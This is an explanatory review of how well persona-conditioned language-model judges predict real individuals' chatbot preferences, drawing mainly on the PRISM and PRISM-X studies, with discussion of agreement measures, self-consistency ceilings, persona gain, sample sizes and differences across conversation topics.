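# Which users and conversation topics persona-conditioned language-model judges predict worst

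## How a judge's prediction is compared with the real person

A persona-conditioned judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that reads a description of a real person (the persona) and predicts what that person would prefer. In a typical test, the judge sees two chatbot answers to the same question and picks the one it predicts the person would prefer. In other tests, it rates a text or answers a survey question as the person would. Researchers also collect the real person's judgment, and agreement is how often, or how closely, the two match. Agreement varies by person and topic, and which people the judge predicts worst depends partly on how the researcher makes the comparison.

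Developers use language models to grade text in bulk, usually with no particular reader in mind. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes these judges as simulating the consensus of a crowd, because developers train and test them on preferences pooled across many raters. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) tested whether a model could instead predict one user's preference. They gave the model the user's profile, the user's question and two answers, and told it to pick the answer this user would most likely prefer and rate its certainty from 1 to 100.

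The main attraction of simulating survey respondents is the low cost. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) contrasts a survey that takes months and costs thousands of dollars with a simulation that takes minutes. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the same motive among behavioural scientists, some of whom also hope to simulate small minorities and other people who are hard to survey. These tend to be the people with the least real data to check a simulation against.

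The people who rated last year's chatbot answers are not available to developers who need ratings for a new model. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses synthetic raters. The team built 1,586 personas from US census records, had OpenAI's GPT-4 fill in their habits and backgrounds, and used GPT-4 again to judge answers in character. Because the personas don't correspond to real people, the team compared the models' judgments with those of human volunteers imitating the same personas. This comparison cannot show which real people a judge gets wrong, because a model and a volunteer can agree with each other and both be wrong about the person they are imitating.

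Personas vary widely in what they contain. For their chat test, Dong and colleagues used nine facts: age, sex, race, country of birth, country of residence, employment, education, marital status and religion. Castricato and colleagues added personality scores, core values and quirks. *PERSONAJUDGE* supplies a rater's earlier judgments, the reasons the rater gave for them, and a record of how the rater used the interface. The most detailed personas come from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, who interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each and put the transcripts into the prompt. In the current version of their study, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched 60.4% of people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, when it had only demographics,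 and 72.8% when it had the interview and the person's other survey answers. These figures are for survey answers, not preferences between chatbot replies.

### The PRISM data

A test on chat preferences needs people who have both described themselves and rated chatbot answers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides both self-descriptions and ratings. The researchers recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the paid-research platform Prolific. Each participant first filled in a survey covering standard demographics, with religion and ethnicity described in their own words. They also wrote a few sentences on their values and a short "constitution" describing how they thought an AI model should behave.

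The researchers then asked each participant for six conversations with language models: two on any topic, two on something important to the participant or expressive of their values, and two on something controversial in their community, culture or country. The participant typed an opening prompt, up to four of 21 models answered, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider position as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The top-rated model then continued the conversation. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers, all linked to participants' profiles.

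To turn these ratings into a test, Dong and colleagues took opening turns and showed the judge two of the answers to each. The judge was right if it picked the answer with the higher score. They treated a gap of ten points or less as a tie and left ties out of their main test, which makes the task easier by removing the pairs with the closest scores.

PRISM's participants are mostly White (64.6%) and mostly native English speakers (59.1%), and 42% were born in the United States or the United Kingdom. Prolific admitted only people fluent in English, and about 99% of the text is in English. Only 31 participants are Muslim and five are Hindu. Of the participants born in Africa, 78% come from South Africa, and of those born in the Middle East, 94% come from Israel. PRISM findings about "African users" therefore mostly describe South Africans who do paid online studies in English.

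Participants chose their own prompts, so if a judge does badly on one group, the cause may be the people or the subjects they raised. Kirk and colleagues found that older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people did, and that Black participants brought up climate change less often than White participants. Still, the topics raised by different groups overlap a fair amount. One cluster of near-identical prompts asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants, and across such clusters people still differed in which answers they liked. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the people rather than the topic, and a judge that only learned which answer is generally better would miss it.

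### Three meanings of "worst"

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of a group's verdicts that the judge predicts correctly. It is the right measure of how often the judge will be wrong about that group, but a poor measure of the judge's skill, because people sometimes give a different verdict when asked the same question again.

The self-consistency ceiling corrects for people's own inconsistency. Park and colleagues asked their participants the same questions again two weeks later and got the same answer 79.5% of the time. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which brought back 530 PRISM participants in 2025, instead compared each person's ranking of four chatbots with their ratings of the same chatbots. The judge's shortfall is the person's self-consistency minus the judge's agreement with that person. Self-consistency also differed by 5.2 points between the most and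 least consistent ideological groups in Park and colleagues' survey data, so some of the difference between groups in a judge's raw agreement may come from the people rather than the judge.

A person's self-consistency is a practical benchmark for a judge's accuracy, but not a strict ceiling, because a judge can in principle beat it. Suppose a person shown a particular pair of answers picks A eight times out of ten. Two independent verdicts from that person match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, while a judge that always picks A is right 80% of the time.

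Some researchers divide by the ceiling, while others subtract. Hullman and colleagues cite one set of simulations, from an earlier version of Park and colleagues' work, as 85% as accurate as the participants themselves, and another set as reaching 88%. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because giving everyone the sample's most common answer, which uses no information about any individual, scores 59.3% in the current version of Park and colleagues' study, or 75% of the 79.5% ceiling.

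Persona gain is how often the judge agrees with the real person when the prompt includes a persona, minus how often the same model agrees without one. This subtracts the agreement that comes from general knowledge of what people like, such as a clear answer over a muddled one, which may explain much of a judge's success. On PRISM chats, Dong and colleagues report 72.8% agreement when the judge had the user's profile and 68.5% when it didn't, a persona gain of 4.3 points, so most of the agreement did not depend on the profile.

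Adding a persona can also make predictions worse. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) studies a different task, grading how relevant search results are to a query, and counts the queries on which adding a persona brought the model's grades closer to those of human graders. The changes were mostly positive or near zero on one collection of queries, but weaker and less consistent on another. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026), on survey simulation, cites several earlier studies as evidence that personas explain little of the variation between individuals.

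An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. A judge predicts the chat preferences of northerners and southerners in some country.

| | Northerners | Southerners |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with persona | 64% | 72% |
| Self-consistency | 68% | 88% |
| Shortfall | 4 points | 16 points |
| Agreement without persona | 58% | 73% |
| Persona gain | +6 points | −1 point |

Northerners have the lower raw agreement, at 64% against 72% for southerners. Southerners have the larger shortfall by a wide margin, because the judge misses much of what they would reliably say. They also have the lower persona gain, since the model predicts their answers slightly better without the persona. But shortfall and persona gain can rank the groups differently. If agreement without the persona had been 63% for northerners and 66% for southerners, the gains would be one point and six points, and northerners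 would rank last on persona gain with every other row unchanged.

The remedies also differ. A developer could immediately improve the result for southerners by deleting the persona, and should then look for a better one. A better persona would probably not help much for northerners, because their verdicts vary so much from one occasion to the next. Reporting only that a judge "works worst for northerners" would leave out these differences.

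### Individuals and averages

Everything so far concerns individual-level accuracy, meaning agreement with one person's answers. Many studies instead measure group-level accuracy, which is how closely the model's predicted spread of answers matches a real group's. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) traces this approach to the first "silicon samples", in which researchers gave a model the backgrounds of real survey respondents and recovered the opinion distributions of many subgroups. That work did not test whether the model matched each person with their own answers.

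Improving a judge's accuracy about individuals can make it less accurate about the group, and vice versa. For example, if 100 people share a persona and 60 prefer answer A while 40 prefer answer B, a judge that predicts A for 60 of them and B for 40 matches the group exactly. If it assigns those predictions at random, it will be right about an individual 52% of the time on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), barely better than a coin flip. In the worst case, all 40 of its B predictions go to people who prefer A, and it is right about only 20 people even though its group total is still correct. A judge that predicts A for everyone is right about 60 people, the best anyone can do from the persona alone, but it overestimates the share who prefer A by 40 percentage points.

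Errors in predicted ratings can also cancel out in the average. If a judge predicts one person's score 20 points too high and another's 20 points too low, its average for the two is exactly right even though both predictions are wrong.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports that, for a US health and nutrition survey, models can give unbiased population estimates after calibration, while individual responses remain hard to predict. One reason is that the model cannot distinguish between people with identical demographic profiles. Chen and colleagues similarly found that, in surveys of attitudes and values, their four models reproduced the overall spread of answers reasonably well, but none predicted individual answers better than the best simple predictor built from real human data. On US attitudes, the models at best matched a lookup table that returns the most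 common answer among people with the same demographics.

Errors can also cancel between groups. If a judge overstates support for some answer by ten points among both Christians and Muslims, the difference between the two groups comes out right although both figures are wrong. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* credits Zerhoudi (2026) with showing this for survey simulators in a test of six models, and with showing that several models can share an error, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right. Group-level results are therefore useful but indirect evidence of which users a judge predicts worst. A group whose average the judge gets badly wrong must contain many people it gets wrong, but a group whose average looks fine may contain just as many.

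### How many judgments a comparison needs

Agreement rates are less precise for small groups. Suppose a judge agrees with a group on 70% of 50 independent judgments. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.127, or about 13 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%.

Comparing two groups takes far more data, because both estimates are uncertain. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, includes a calculation of this kind based on the standard approximation for two proportions. With agreement rates p₁ and p₂, the number of judgments needed in each group is roughly

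n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. By this formula, detecting a five-point gap, which would matter a good deal in practice, takes about 1,370 judgments per group for 70% against 65%, and about 1,310 for 72.5% against 67.5%.

PRISM's smaller groups fall far short of that. Participants who chatted had 5.7 conversations each on average, so the 31 Muslims supply at most about 177 conversations. Comparing them with the much larger non-religious group helps somewhat, but with one judgment per conversation, a study could reliably detect only gaps of around ten points or more. The five Hindus supply fewer than 30 conversations, too few for any percentage to be informative.

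Even these calculations are optimistic, because they treat every judgment as independent. If someone has unusual tastes, the judge may mispredict all six of their verdicts. Miller quantified this clustering problem for model evaluations in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), as *evalci* notes, and ignoring it makes the margin of error look smaller than it is. The usual correction divides the number of judgments by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number per person and ρ is how strongly one person's results correlate. With 5.7 conversations each and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the 177 conversations are equivalent to about 91 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from seven points to nine. Running the judge ten times on the same pair of answers also doesn't add people to the sample.

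A group can rank worst by chance. If a judge predicts ten groups equally well, with 70% accuracy, and each group is scored on 50 judgments, the lowest of the ten scores will average about 60%. When many small groups are ranked, the lowest score will often belong to one of the smallest, because scores from small samples vary most. *evalci* corrects for this by adjusting the significance tests for every comparison made, including any a researcher might not report.

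## The first test of personalized judges, and how agreement varies with the task

By 2024, researchers building personalized chatbots were using persona-conditioned judges to evaluate them, with little evidence that the judges predicted real people's preferences. Dong and colleagues ran the first broad check, in which four models chose between two options on each of four datasets. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (listed in the appendix as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o), Meta's Llama 3 70B, and Cohere's Command R+. Newer models have replaced all four, so the exact percentages are out of date, but the reasons the tasks differed still apply.

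Guessing would be right half the time on every task. GPT-4 did as follows:

| Dataset | What the judge had to pick | With persona | Without persona | Persona gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | The text this person wrote | 94.6% | not tested | – |
| PRISM | The chatbot answer this person rated higher | 72.8% | 68.5% | 4.3 points |
| OpinionQA | The survey answer this person gave | 63.5% | 57.5% | 6.0 points |
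| Empathic Conversations | The essay this person wrote | 59.1% | 49.8% | 9.3 points |

Only the PRISM task measures preferences between chatbot answers. OpinionQA measures survey answers, and the Reddit and empathy tasks measure whether the judge can tell who wrote a text. GPT-4 averaged 72.5% across the four tasks, compared with the 80% or more that earlier researchers had reported for ordinary judges. The Reddit task raises GPT-4's average, which is 65.1% without it.

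### Why the tasks differ so much

The Reddit task is close to reading comprehension. Its dataset was built to test whether a model can infer personal facts from what someone writes. Someone who remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school, for example, is probably in their late forties, because the series aired in 1990 and 1991. No two users had answered the same question, so Dong and colleagues paired the target user's answer with one that a user with a similar profile gave to a different question. If the profile states an age and one of the answers reveals that age, the judge only has to match them. Dong and colleagues concede that this may not be personalization.

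The empathy task has the opposite problem. Participants read a distressing news article and wrote a short reaction, and the judge had to identify the author from age, sex, race, education, income and personality scores. Most people react to terrible news in much the same way, so the essays contain few clues. Without a persona, the judge had no basis for identifying the author, so it scored at chance.

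For the survey task, the team picked one two-option question from each of 15 topics and sampled 200 people's answers to each. The personas for this task included political party and ideology, which the PRISM personas lacked. With only 15 questions, a different set might have given a noticeably different result.

A judge can settle many PRISM pairs on answer quality alone, because the models that wrote the answers varied in ability. In the first version of their paper, Dong and colleagues wrote that the better answer was often evident regardless of the persona. They left this explanation out of the main text of the published version, but the 68.5% agreement without a persona supports it.

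A judge that is right 73% of the time overall could be doing little better than chance on the pairs where people disagree. Suppose PRISM pairs are either obvious, so the judge always gets them right, or contested, so it can only guess without a persona. An accuracy of 68.5% without the persona then implies that 37% of pairs are obvious, since 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.5 = 0.685. To reach 72.8% with the persona, the judge needs to be right on only 57% of the contested pairs. This is a rough estimate, since real pairs don't divide so neatly.

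The persona gains need some caution. The caption of the table that reports them names Command R+, but the with-persona figures are identical to GPT-4's, so the caption is probably a mistake. In the published version, GPT-4 got only 59% to 61% of PRISM pairs right when given just the person's location, ethnicity or education, well below the 68.5% it got with no persona. In the first version, it got about 73% right when given only the person's religion, the same as with all nine facts. It isn't clear why one fact should be much worse than none, or why religion alone should work as well as all nine. If small changes to the prompt can move the score by ten points or more, a gain of 4.3 points is not very reliable.

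### Persona sparsity and the certainty threshold

Dong and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to what they call persona sparsity, meaning that the facts in a persona often have little bearing on the question. In their example, knowing that someone is a doctor does little to help predict what they like to drink.

The team's remedy was to trust only the predictions the judge rated as highly certain. On the prompt's 100-point certainty scale, a score above 80 meant the profile contained direct evidence for the choice, and a score of 20 or below meant it contained almost none. The team set the threshold at 80 by hand. They had also tried letting the judge declare a tie, but the models rarely did.

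On PRISM, GPT-4 cleared the certainty threshold on 120 of 991 pairs. It was right on 90% of those and 70% of the rest. On the survey questions, it cleared the threshold for 480 of 3,015 answers, and was right on 80% of those and 60% of the rest. Keeping only the judgments that cleared the threshold therefore made accuracy about 17 points higher than it was across all judgments on both tasks, but discarded 88% of the chat pairs and 84% of the survey answers. On the empathy essays, GPT-4 cleared the threshold only four times in 506.

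Other models' certainty was less useful. GPT-3.5's certainty reached the threshold on 2,890 of 2,992 survey answers, but it was right on 57% of those. Command R+ did about as well as GPT-4 on PRISM, getting 133 of 149 right, but its certainty reached the threshold on only two survey answers.

The judge may also be highly certain about a chat pair because one answer is obviously better, despite the prompt's instructions about the profile. When Dong and colleagues cut the persona to religion alone, GPT-4 still cleared the certainty threshold on 92 pairs, down from 120, and was right on 88% of them. Religion alone is unlikely to have decided so many pairs. The published version's single-fact tests are evidence against this explanation, since no PRISM pair cleared the threshold in any of them. If most pairs that clear the threshold contain a plainly bad answer, the threshold selects easy cases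 and reveals little about how well the judge can infer the person's preferences.

To see how well humans could predict answers from the same profiles, the team recruited 30 Americans through Prolific. Three people predicted the respondent's answer to each of 300 of the survey items, and the team used the majority vote. The majority vote was right on 190 items (63.3%) and GPT-4 on 187 (62.3%). Individual annotators were right 59.6% of the time.

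This near tie suggests that the profiles limited accuracy more than the model did, although people and models could also share the same wrong stereotypes. Park and colleagues' better predictions from long interviews also suggest that thin profiles are a large part of the problem. Dong and colleagues report that GPT-4 was right on 38 of the 48 items where it was confident (79.2%), while the humans were right on 30 of the 42 where they were confident (71.4%). The margin of error on the difference is about 18 points, so this is weak evidence that the model is better. The human comparison covered only survey answers, and strangers might be better or worse at guessing which chatbot reply someone prefers.

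### What the threshold could do to small groups

Dong and colleagues don't break down their results by age, religion, country or any other trait listed in the personas, so their study can't identify the worst-predicted users. Discarding cases below the certainty threshold makes those users harder to identify, because it could remove some groups more than others. A model trained on a lot of text about American conservatives may be confident about what one of them would choose, but it may rarely be confident about someone from a country or religion that its training data barely covers.

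Suppose 900 pairs come from a majority group and 100 from a minority, and the judge clears the threshold on 13% of the majority's pairs (117) and 3% of the minority's (3). If the judge is right on 108 of the 117 majority pairs and wrong on all 3 minority pairs, its accuracy on these 120 pairs is still 90%.

The bias could also run in the opposite direction. A judge with a strong stereotype of some group would report high certainty about its members and often be wrong. PRISM's 120 high-certainty pairs are too few to show which way the bias runs for small groups. Muslims make up about 2% of participants, so they would account for two or three of those pairs if every group met the threshold at the same rate. A developer who uses a threshold should at least report how many cases it removes from each group.

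### Pairs on which people could disagree

PRISM pairs in which one answer is obviously better make it hard to test whether a judge understands individuals. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tried to remove them in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. They first kept only users with at least five pairs, which left 52,580 pairs. They then asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, whether two reasonable people could disagree about which answer was better. Requests for a story, advice or an explanation usually qualified, while sums, translations and questions with a single correct answer did not. This cut the set to 26,663. Finally, they ran five models as ordinary judges and dropped the pairs on which all five agreed, which left 16,705.

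Judges did far worse on these pairs. With Dong and colleagues' demographic prompt, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the real person 53.9% of the time, whereas the older Llama 3 70B had scored 72.2% in Dong and colleagues' own test. Part of the drop comes from the screening for disagreement, which lowers any model's score by removing pairs that models find easy. Ryan and colleagues also included later turns of the conversations, where both answers came from the same model, according to Kirk and colleagues. Dong and colleagues used only opening turns, where the answers came from different models and probably differed more in quality.

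The gain in accuracy from demographics also nearly disappeared. It was 3.3 points for the smallest Llama model, 1.3 for the middle one and −0.5 for the largest, and each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 1.2 points.

Ryan and colleagues had more success with people's past choices. Their method, SynthesizeMe, has a model guess why a user preferred one answer to another and keeps the reasoning only when it leads to the right prediction. The model does this ten times, picks the set of explanations that best predicts the same user's other choices, and writes a persona from that set. The method then adds the user's most informative past choices to the prompt. With the 70B model, accuracy on PRISM rose from 54.4% with no personalization to 57.0% with the full method. The past choices alone did slightly better, at 57.8%. The written persona alone scored 53.8%, so a prose description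 of the user did not help this model, even when it was based on the user's own behaviour.

The best predictor on these pairs was an ordinary reward model, a model that learns from human comparisons to score answers. Ryan and colleagues trained it on the rest of the PRISM data and gave it no description of the user. It was right 61.7% to 64.3% of the time, depending on its size, and adding SynthesizeMe's personas made no clear difference. So even on pairs chosen because reasonable people could disagree, knowing what PRISM participants generally prefer helped more than knowing about the individual user. Many of these pairs probably have an answer that most participants would prefer.

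Later work has improved on this only modestly. *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compresses a user's past choices into a small set of codes shared across users, then combines them with the current conversation to predict the next choice. With the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it reached 59.4% accuracy on PRISM, against 56.3% without personalization. When the new conversation was unlike the user's earlier ones, accuracy fell by about 4 points for EpiPersona and by 14 and 18 points for two rival methods, one of which was SynthesizeMe. All three losses are larger than the 3.1-point gain from personalization, so a judge that has learned someone's preferences from conversations about recipes may be little use when that person asks about immigration.

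### Factual, creative and value-laden prompts

No published study appears to report a personalized judge's agreement with real users separately for factual, creative and value-laden prompts. PRISM doesn't label its conversations this way. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) counts 3,093 unguided conversations in PRISM, 2,427 about controversial topics and 2,440 about the participant's values, but an unguided conversation could be a request for a poem or a question about tax. PRISM-X, in which Kirk and colleagues tested returning participants in four kinds of conversation, comes closest to a split by subject.

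A useful comparison would report each category's persona gain as well as its raw agreement. This would separate prompts where most people prefer the same answer from prompts where they disagree in ways the persona predicts.

The best evidence on factual prompts comes from a statistical model of votes, which did not use a persona-conditioned judge. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed about 128,000 English-language votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbot answers. They had a language model score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, then estimated how much accuracy and style affected people's choices. Accuracy mattered most, especially when one answer was badly wrong. With style held equal, a typical user would pick an answer scoring 7 over one scoring 3 about 73% of the time, but one scoring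 10 over one scoring 7 only 57% of the time.

Preferences about style varied much more. A typical user slightly prefers an answer with a table, but an estimated 42% of users prefer answers without one, and 46% dislike emoji. People can therefore disagree about two roughly correct answers to a factual question, and their disagreement will be about presentation. Demographic personas seem poorly suited to predicting these preferences, since a person's age or religion doesn't obviously indicate whether they like tables.

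Fradkin and colleagues also simulated a service that picks the best of ten models' answers, to estimate how much knowing a person's tastes could help. They predicted that users would prefer its pick to the best single model's answer 54% of the time if it used only the prompt, and 65% of the time if it also took each user's tastes into account. These predictions come from the fitted model and were not checked against new votes. The analysis treats every vote as independent, so some of the apparent variation between people may come from the same person wanting different things on different days. It includes no demographic information, so it can't show whose tastes are furthest from the average.

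For creative and cultural subjects there is a benchmark that reports results by topic, although it doesn't use real users' verdicts. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, took questions from real users along with lists of what each user wanted covered. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote one answer that met the user's list and one that avoided it, and a judge was right if it picked the answer that met the list. Of the 22 models they tested, 19 did worst on arts and entertainment, compared with lifestyle and with society and culture:

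| Model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |

The gaps are only a few points, each figure has a margin of error of about three points, and all the models judged the same pairs, so 19 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it looks. Gemini 3 Flash also had the advantage of judging its own writing. These scores come from judges that saw no information about the user. Their accuracy was well above 50% partly because the answers that met the list were also better in general. Human raters scored those answers 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 4.3 to 4.6 for the others. Accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues added the user's raw history to the prompt, but recovered when they first trained a separate model to turn the history into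 a list of what the user probably wanted.

The topics don't match the three categories either. A question about a film's release date would count as arts and entertainment, and a question about etiquette could count as society and culture without involving deeper values.

Dong and colleagues' survey result is at best weak evidence of how well persona-conditioned judges handle value-laden prompts. When the persona included party and ideology, GPT-4 predicted 63.5% of survey answers correctly, six points more than without the persona. But people don't necessarily prefer chatbot answers that share their opinions. Someone with firm views on abortion may still prefer a balanced reply, or may care mainly that the reply isn't a lecture.

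Data cleaning may also hide disagreement on these prompts. Dong and colleagues removed every chatbot refusal because models differ in how often they refuse and people usually rate refusals low. But on controversial subjects, people also disagree about whether a chatbot should answer at all, and a test without refusals can't measure how well a judge predicts who would welcome one.

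## Real and simulated PRISM users across four kinds of conversation

PRISM-X appears to be the only study that compares a persona-conditioned judge with the people it imitates across four kinds of conversation. It measures how each person ranks four chatbots after talking to them. In September 2025, about two years after the original study, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants, born in 52 countries. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o imitate each participant and compared its rankings with the person's own.

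### The experiment

Each participant completed four sessions: one on any subject they liked, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each session, the participant typed an opening message, saw an answer from each of four unlabelled models and picked the best one. They then had two minutes to talk to the models, dividing the time as they pleased. Finally, they rated each model from 0 to 100 and ranked all four.

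One of the four models was generic, and another had a description of the participant in its prompt. Kirk and colleagues had trained the other two on PRISM ratings. One learned from everyone's ratings pooled together, and the other also learned something about each individual's tastes. All four had instructions to answer in about 50 words.

Participants preferred the two trained models. The individually trained model had 1.7 times the generic model's odds of being ranked first, the pooled model had 1.6 times, and the model with the personal description had 0.8 times. The two trained models' rankings did not differ detectably, so learning about the individual added little to learning what PRISM participants generally like.

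GPT-4o's persona contained the participant's demographics, the description of their values and their "constitution" for AI models. In 2025, 92% of participants agreed that the constitution they wrote in 2023 still represented their preferences, so an outdated persona probably explains little of the error. Their use of chatbots had changed much more, with 5.3% using one daily in 2023 and 32.3% in 2025.

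The researchers tested GPT-4o under three conditions:

- **Transcripts:** GPT-4o read the real person's four conversations and ranked the models as that person would.
- **Own conversations:** GPT-4o received only the session's instructions, such as to discuss something controversial. It then talked to the four models in character and ranked them.
- **Seeded conversations:** GPT-4o started with the person's real opening message and continued the conversations itself.

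The comparison covers 1,855 sessions from 497 participants, after the researchers excluded sessions with technical errors.

### Comparing two rankings of four models

Kirk and colleagues scored each session with Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two rankings order the same items. Four models form six pairs. Tau is the number of pairs that the two rankings order the same way minus the number they order differently, all divided by six.

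Suppose a participant ranks the models A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them B, A, C, D. The rankings differ only in the order of A and B, one of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. If the judge answers B, D, A, C instead, it gets three pairs right and three wrong, and tau is zero. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and random guessing averages zero.

If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + tau) / 2. The table below adds this share to the published results. Its last row is the self-consistency ceiling.

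| | Mean tau | Pairs in the right order | Favourite identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, own conversations | 0.11 | 55.5% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, transcripts | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 78.5% | 68.8% |

GPT-4o did about as well in the seeded condition as in the own-conversations condition, with a tau of about 0.1 and 32% of favourites identified. It beat chance in every condition, but its accuracy in identifying favourites was only about a third of the way from chance to the ceiling when it used transcripts, and about a sixth of the way when it held its own conversations.

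The 61% is also well below the 72.8% that Dong and colleagues reported for GPT-4 on the original PRISM chats, probably because PRISM-X had fewer easy pairs.

### How much of the agreement is about the individual

A judge could match GPT-4o's tau without knowing anything about the individual. If participants' rankings followed the odds above, the individually trained model would come first in about 1.7 / (1.7 + 1.6 + 1 + 0.8), or 33%, of sessions. A judge who knew the crowd's ranking and predicted it for every participant would therefore identify about a third of favourites and order about 61% of pairs correctly, a tau of 0.22. GPT-4o's figures for its own conversations, 32.3% and 0.11, are no better than that, although the estimate is rough and GPT-4o had the harder task of working out which answers people generally like without knowing which model wrote them.

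The 40.1% from transcripts does beat that fixed prediction. The transcripts also include the participant's side of the conversation, so GPT-4o could see whether the person seemed pleased or annoyed. Kirk and colleagues didn't run a condition without the persona, so the persona gain can't be calculated.

GPT-4o's general preferences were close to the participants'. In the transcript condition, it rewarded length, specific detail, flattery and friendliness about as much as they did. When it held its own conversations, the main difference was that it valued a model's attempts to build a relationship less than the participants did.

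The ceiling of 0.57 is probably higher than the agreement between two sessions on different days, because participants who rate and rank the same conversations within minutes are likely to be consistent. It is even less suitable for the own-conversations condition, where the person and GPT-4o ranked different conversations. A fairer ceiling would come from participants who repeated the whole session with a new opening message, but nobody has measured this.

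Other measures of preference agreed less well. The model a participant contacted first, or talked to most, was their stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time. A judge trained to predict engagement could therefore accurately predict what people do and still be wrong about what they say they prefer.

### The test of conversation domains

The appendix to PRISM-X tests whether tau depended on the kind of conversation, using a statistical model that allows for repeated sessions by the same person. The model takes unguided conversations as its baseline and estimates how far each other domain differs from them. Adding those differences to the baseline gives the following mean taus:

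| Domain | Transcripts | Seeded conversations | Own conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Emotional wellbeing | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Values | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Controversy | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

With transcripts, domain made no detectable difference. The largest gap was 0.03, but the 95% interval for controversy ran from −0.06 to 0.06, so modest differences are still possible. Domain made no detectable difference in the seeded condition either.

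When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it did worst on unguided chat. Compared with unguided chat, its tau was 0.11 higher for values, 0.08 higher for emotional wellbeing and 0.04 higher for controversy, though the controversy difference could easily be chance. There were nine comparisons with unguided chat across the three conditions. After a standard correction for that many tests, the values result would probably still be significant, but the emotional wellbeing result would not.

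This is surprising because we would expect value-laden conversations to be the hardest to predict. PRISM's designers asked for conversations about values and controversy because they expected people to disagree in them, and a judge that relies only on the average preference should do worst where people disagree most.

That argument leaves out how informative the persona is. Someone's statement of their values may help a lot in predicting how they want a chatbot to discuss religion, but not at all in predicting how they want it to suggest a recipe. Predictions could therefore be more accurate for conversations about values, even if people disagree more in them, provided the persona explains enough of the disagreement. Dong and colleagues' idea of persona sparsity leads to the same prediction.

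The seeded condition, which gives GPT-4o the person's real opening message, is evidence against the idea that unguided sessions are hard mainly because GPT-4o has to guess what the person would talk about. If that were the main problem, the opening message should have raised the unguided tau towards the tau for values. The unguided tau rose only from 0.06 to 0.09, while the tau for values fell from 0.17 to 0.10.

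A third explanation fits both results better, though Kirk and colleagues didn't test it. When GPT-4o wrote its own opening message in a values session, it could start from the values listed in its persona and then judge how each model responded to them. A real person's opening message may have little to do with their profile. Messages did repeat the user's profile more in values sessions than in unguided ones, by 2.3 points on a ten-point scale, but this estimate combines real and simulated users.

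People's tastes also change with the subject in ways that don't depend on who they are. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 of the opening answers rated in the original PRISM study. Participants generally preferred longer answers, especially on controversial subjects, where they also penalised refusals and disclaimers less. A judge could learn both patterns without any persona, so good agreement on controversial chats wouldn't show that it had captured the individual's preferences.

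The domain test is therefore weak evidence that everyday conversation is harder to predict than conversation about values. The difference appears only when the simulator chooses the whole conversation. Kirk and colleagues also report a single self-consistency ceiling for all sessions, so the difference may exist because participants were more consistent about values.

### What simulated users talk about

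GPT-4o's simulated conversations covered different subjects from the real ones. The researchers grouped opening messages by similarity and checked whether each group came mostly from people or from GPT-4o. GPT-4o's messages were more often about familiar policy debates such as remote work, work–life balance and universal basic income. Only real participants raised abortion, Israel–Palestine and UK immigration. They also discussed events after GPT-4o's training data ended, including the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk.

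Kirk and colleagues attribute the missing political subjects to safety training, which makes models reluctant to bring up sensitive issues. A developer who relied on these simulated users would learn little about how a new chatbot handles the subjects some people care about most. The gap could affect some groups more than others. PRISM-X included 14 people born in Israel and 114 born in the UK, for example, but the study doesn't report who raised which subject.

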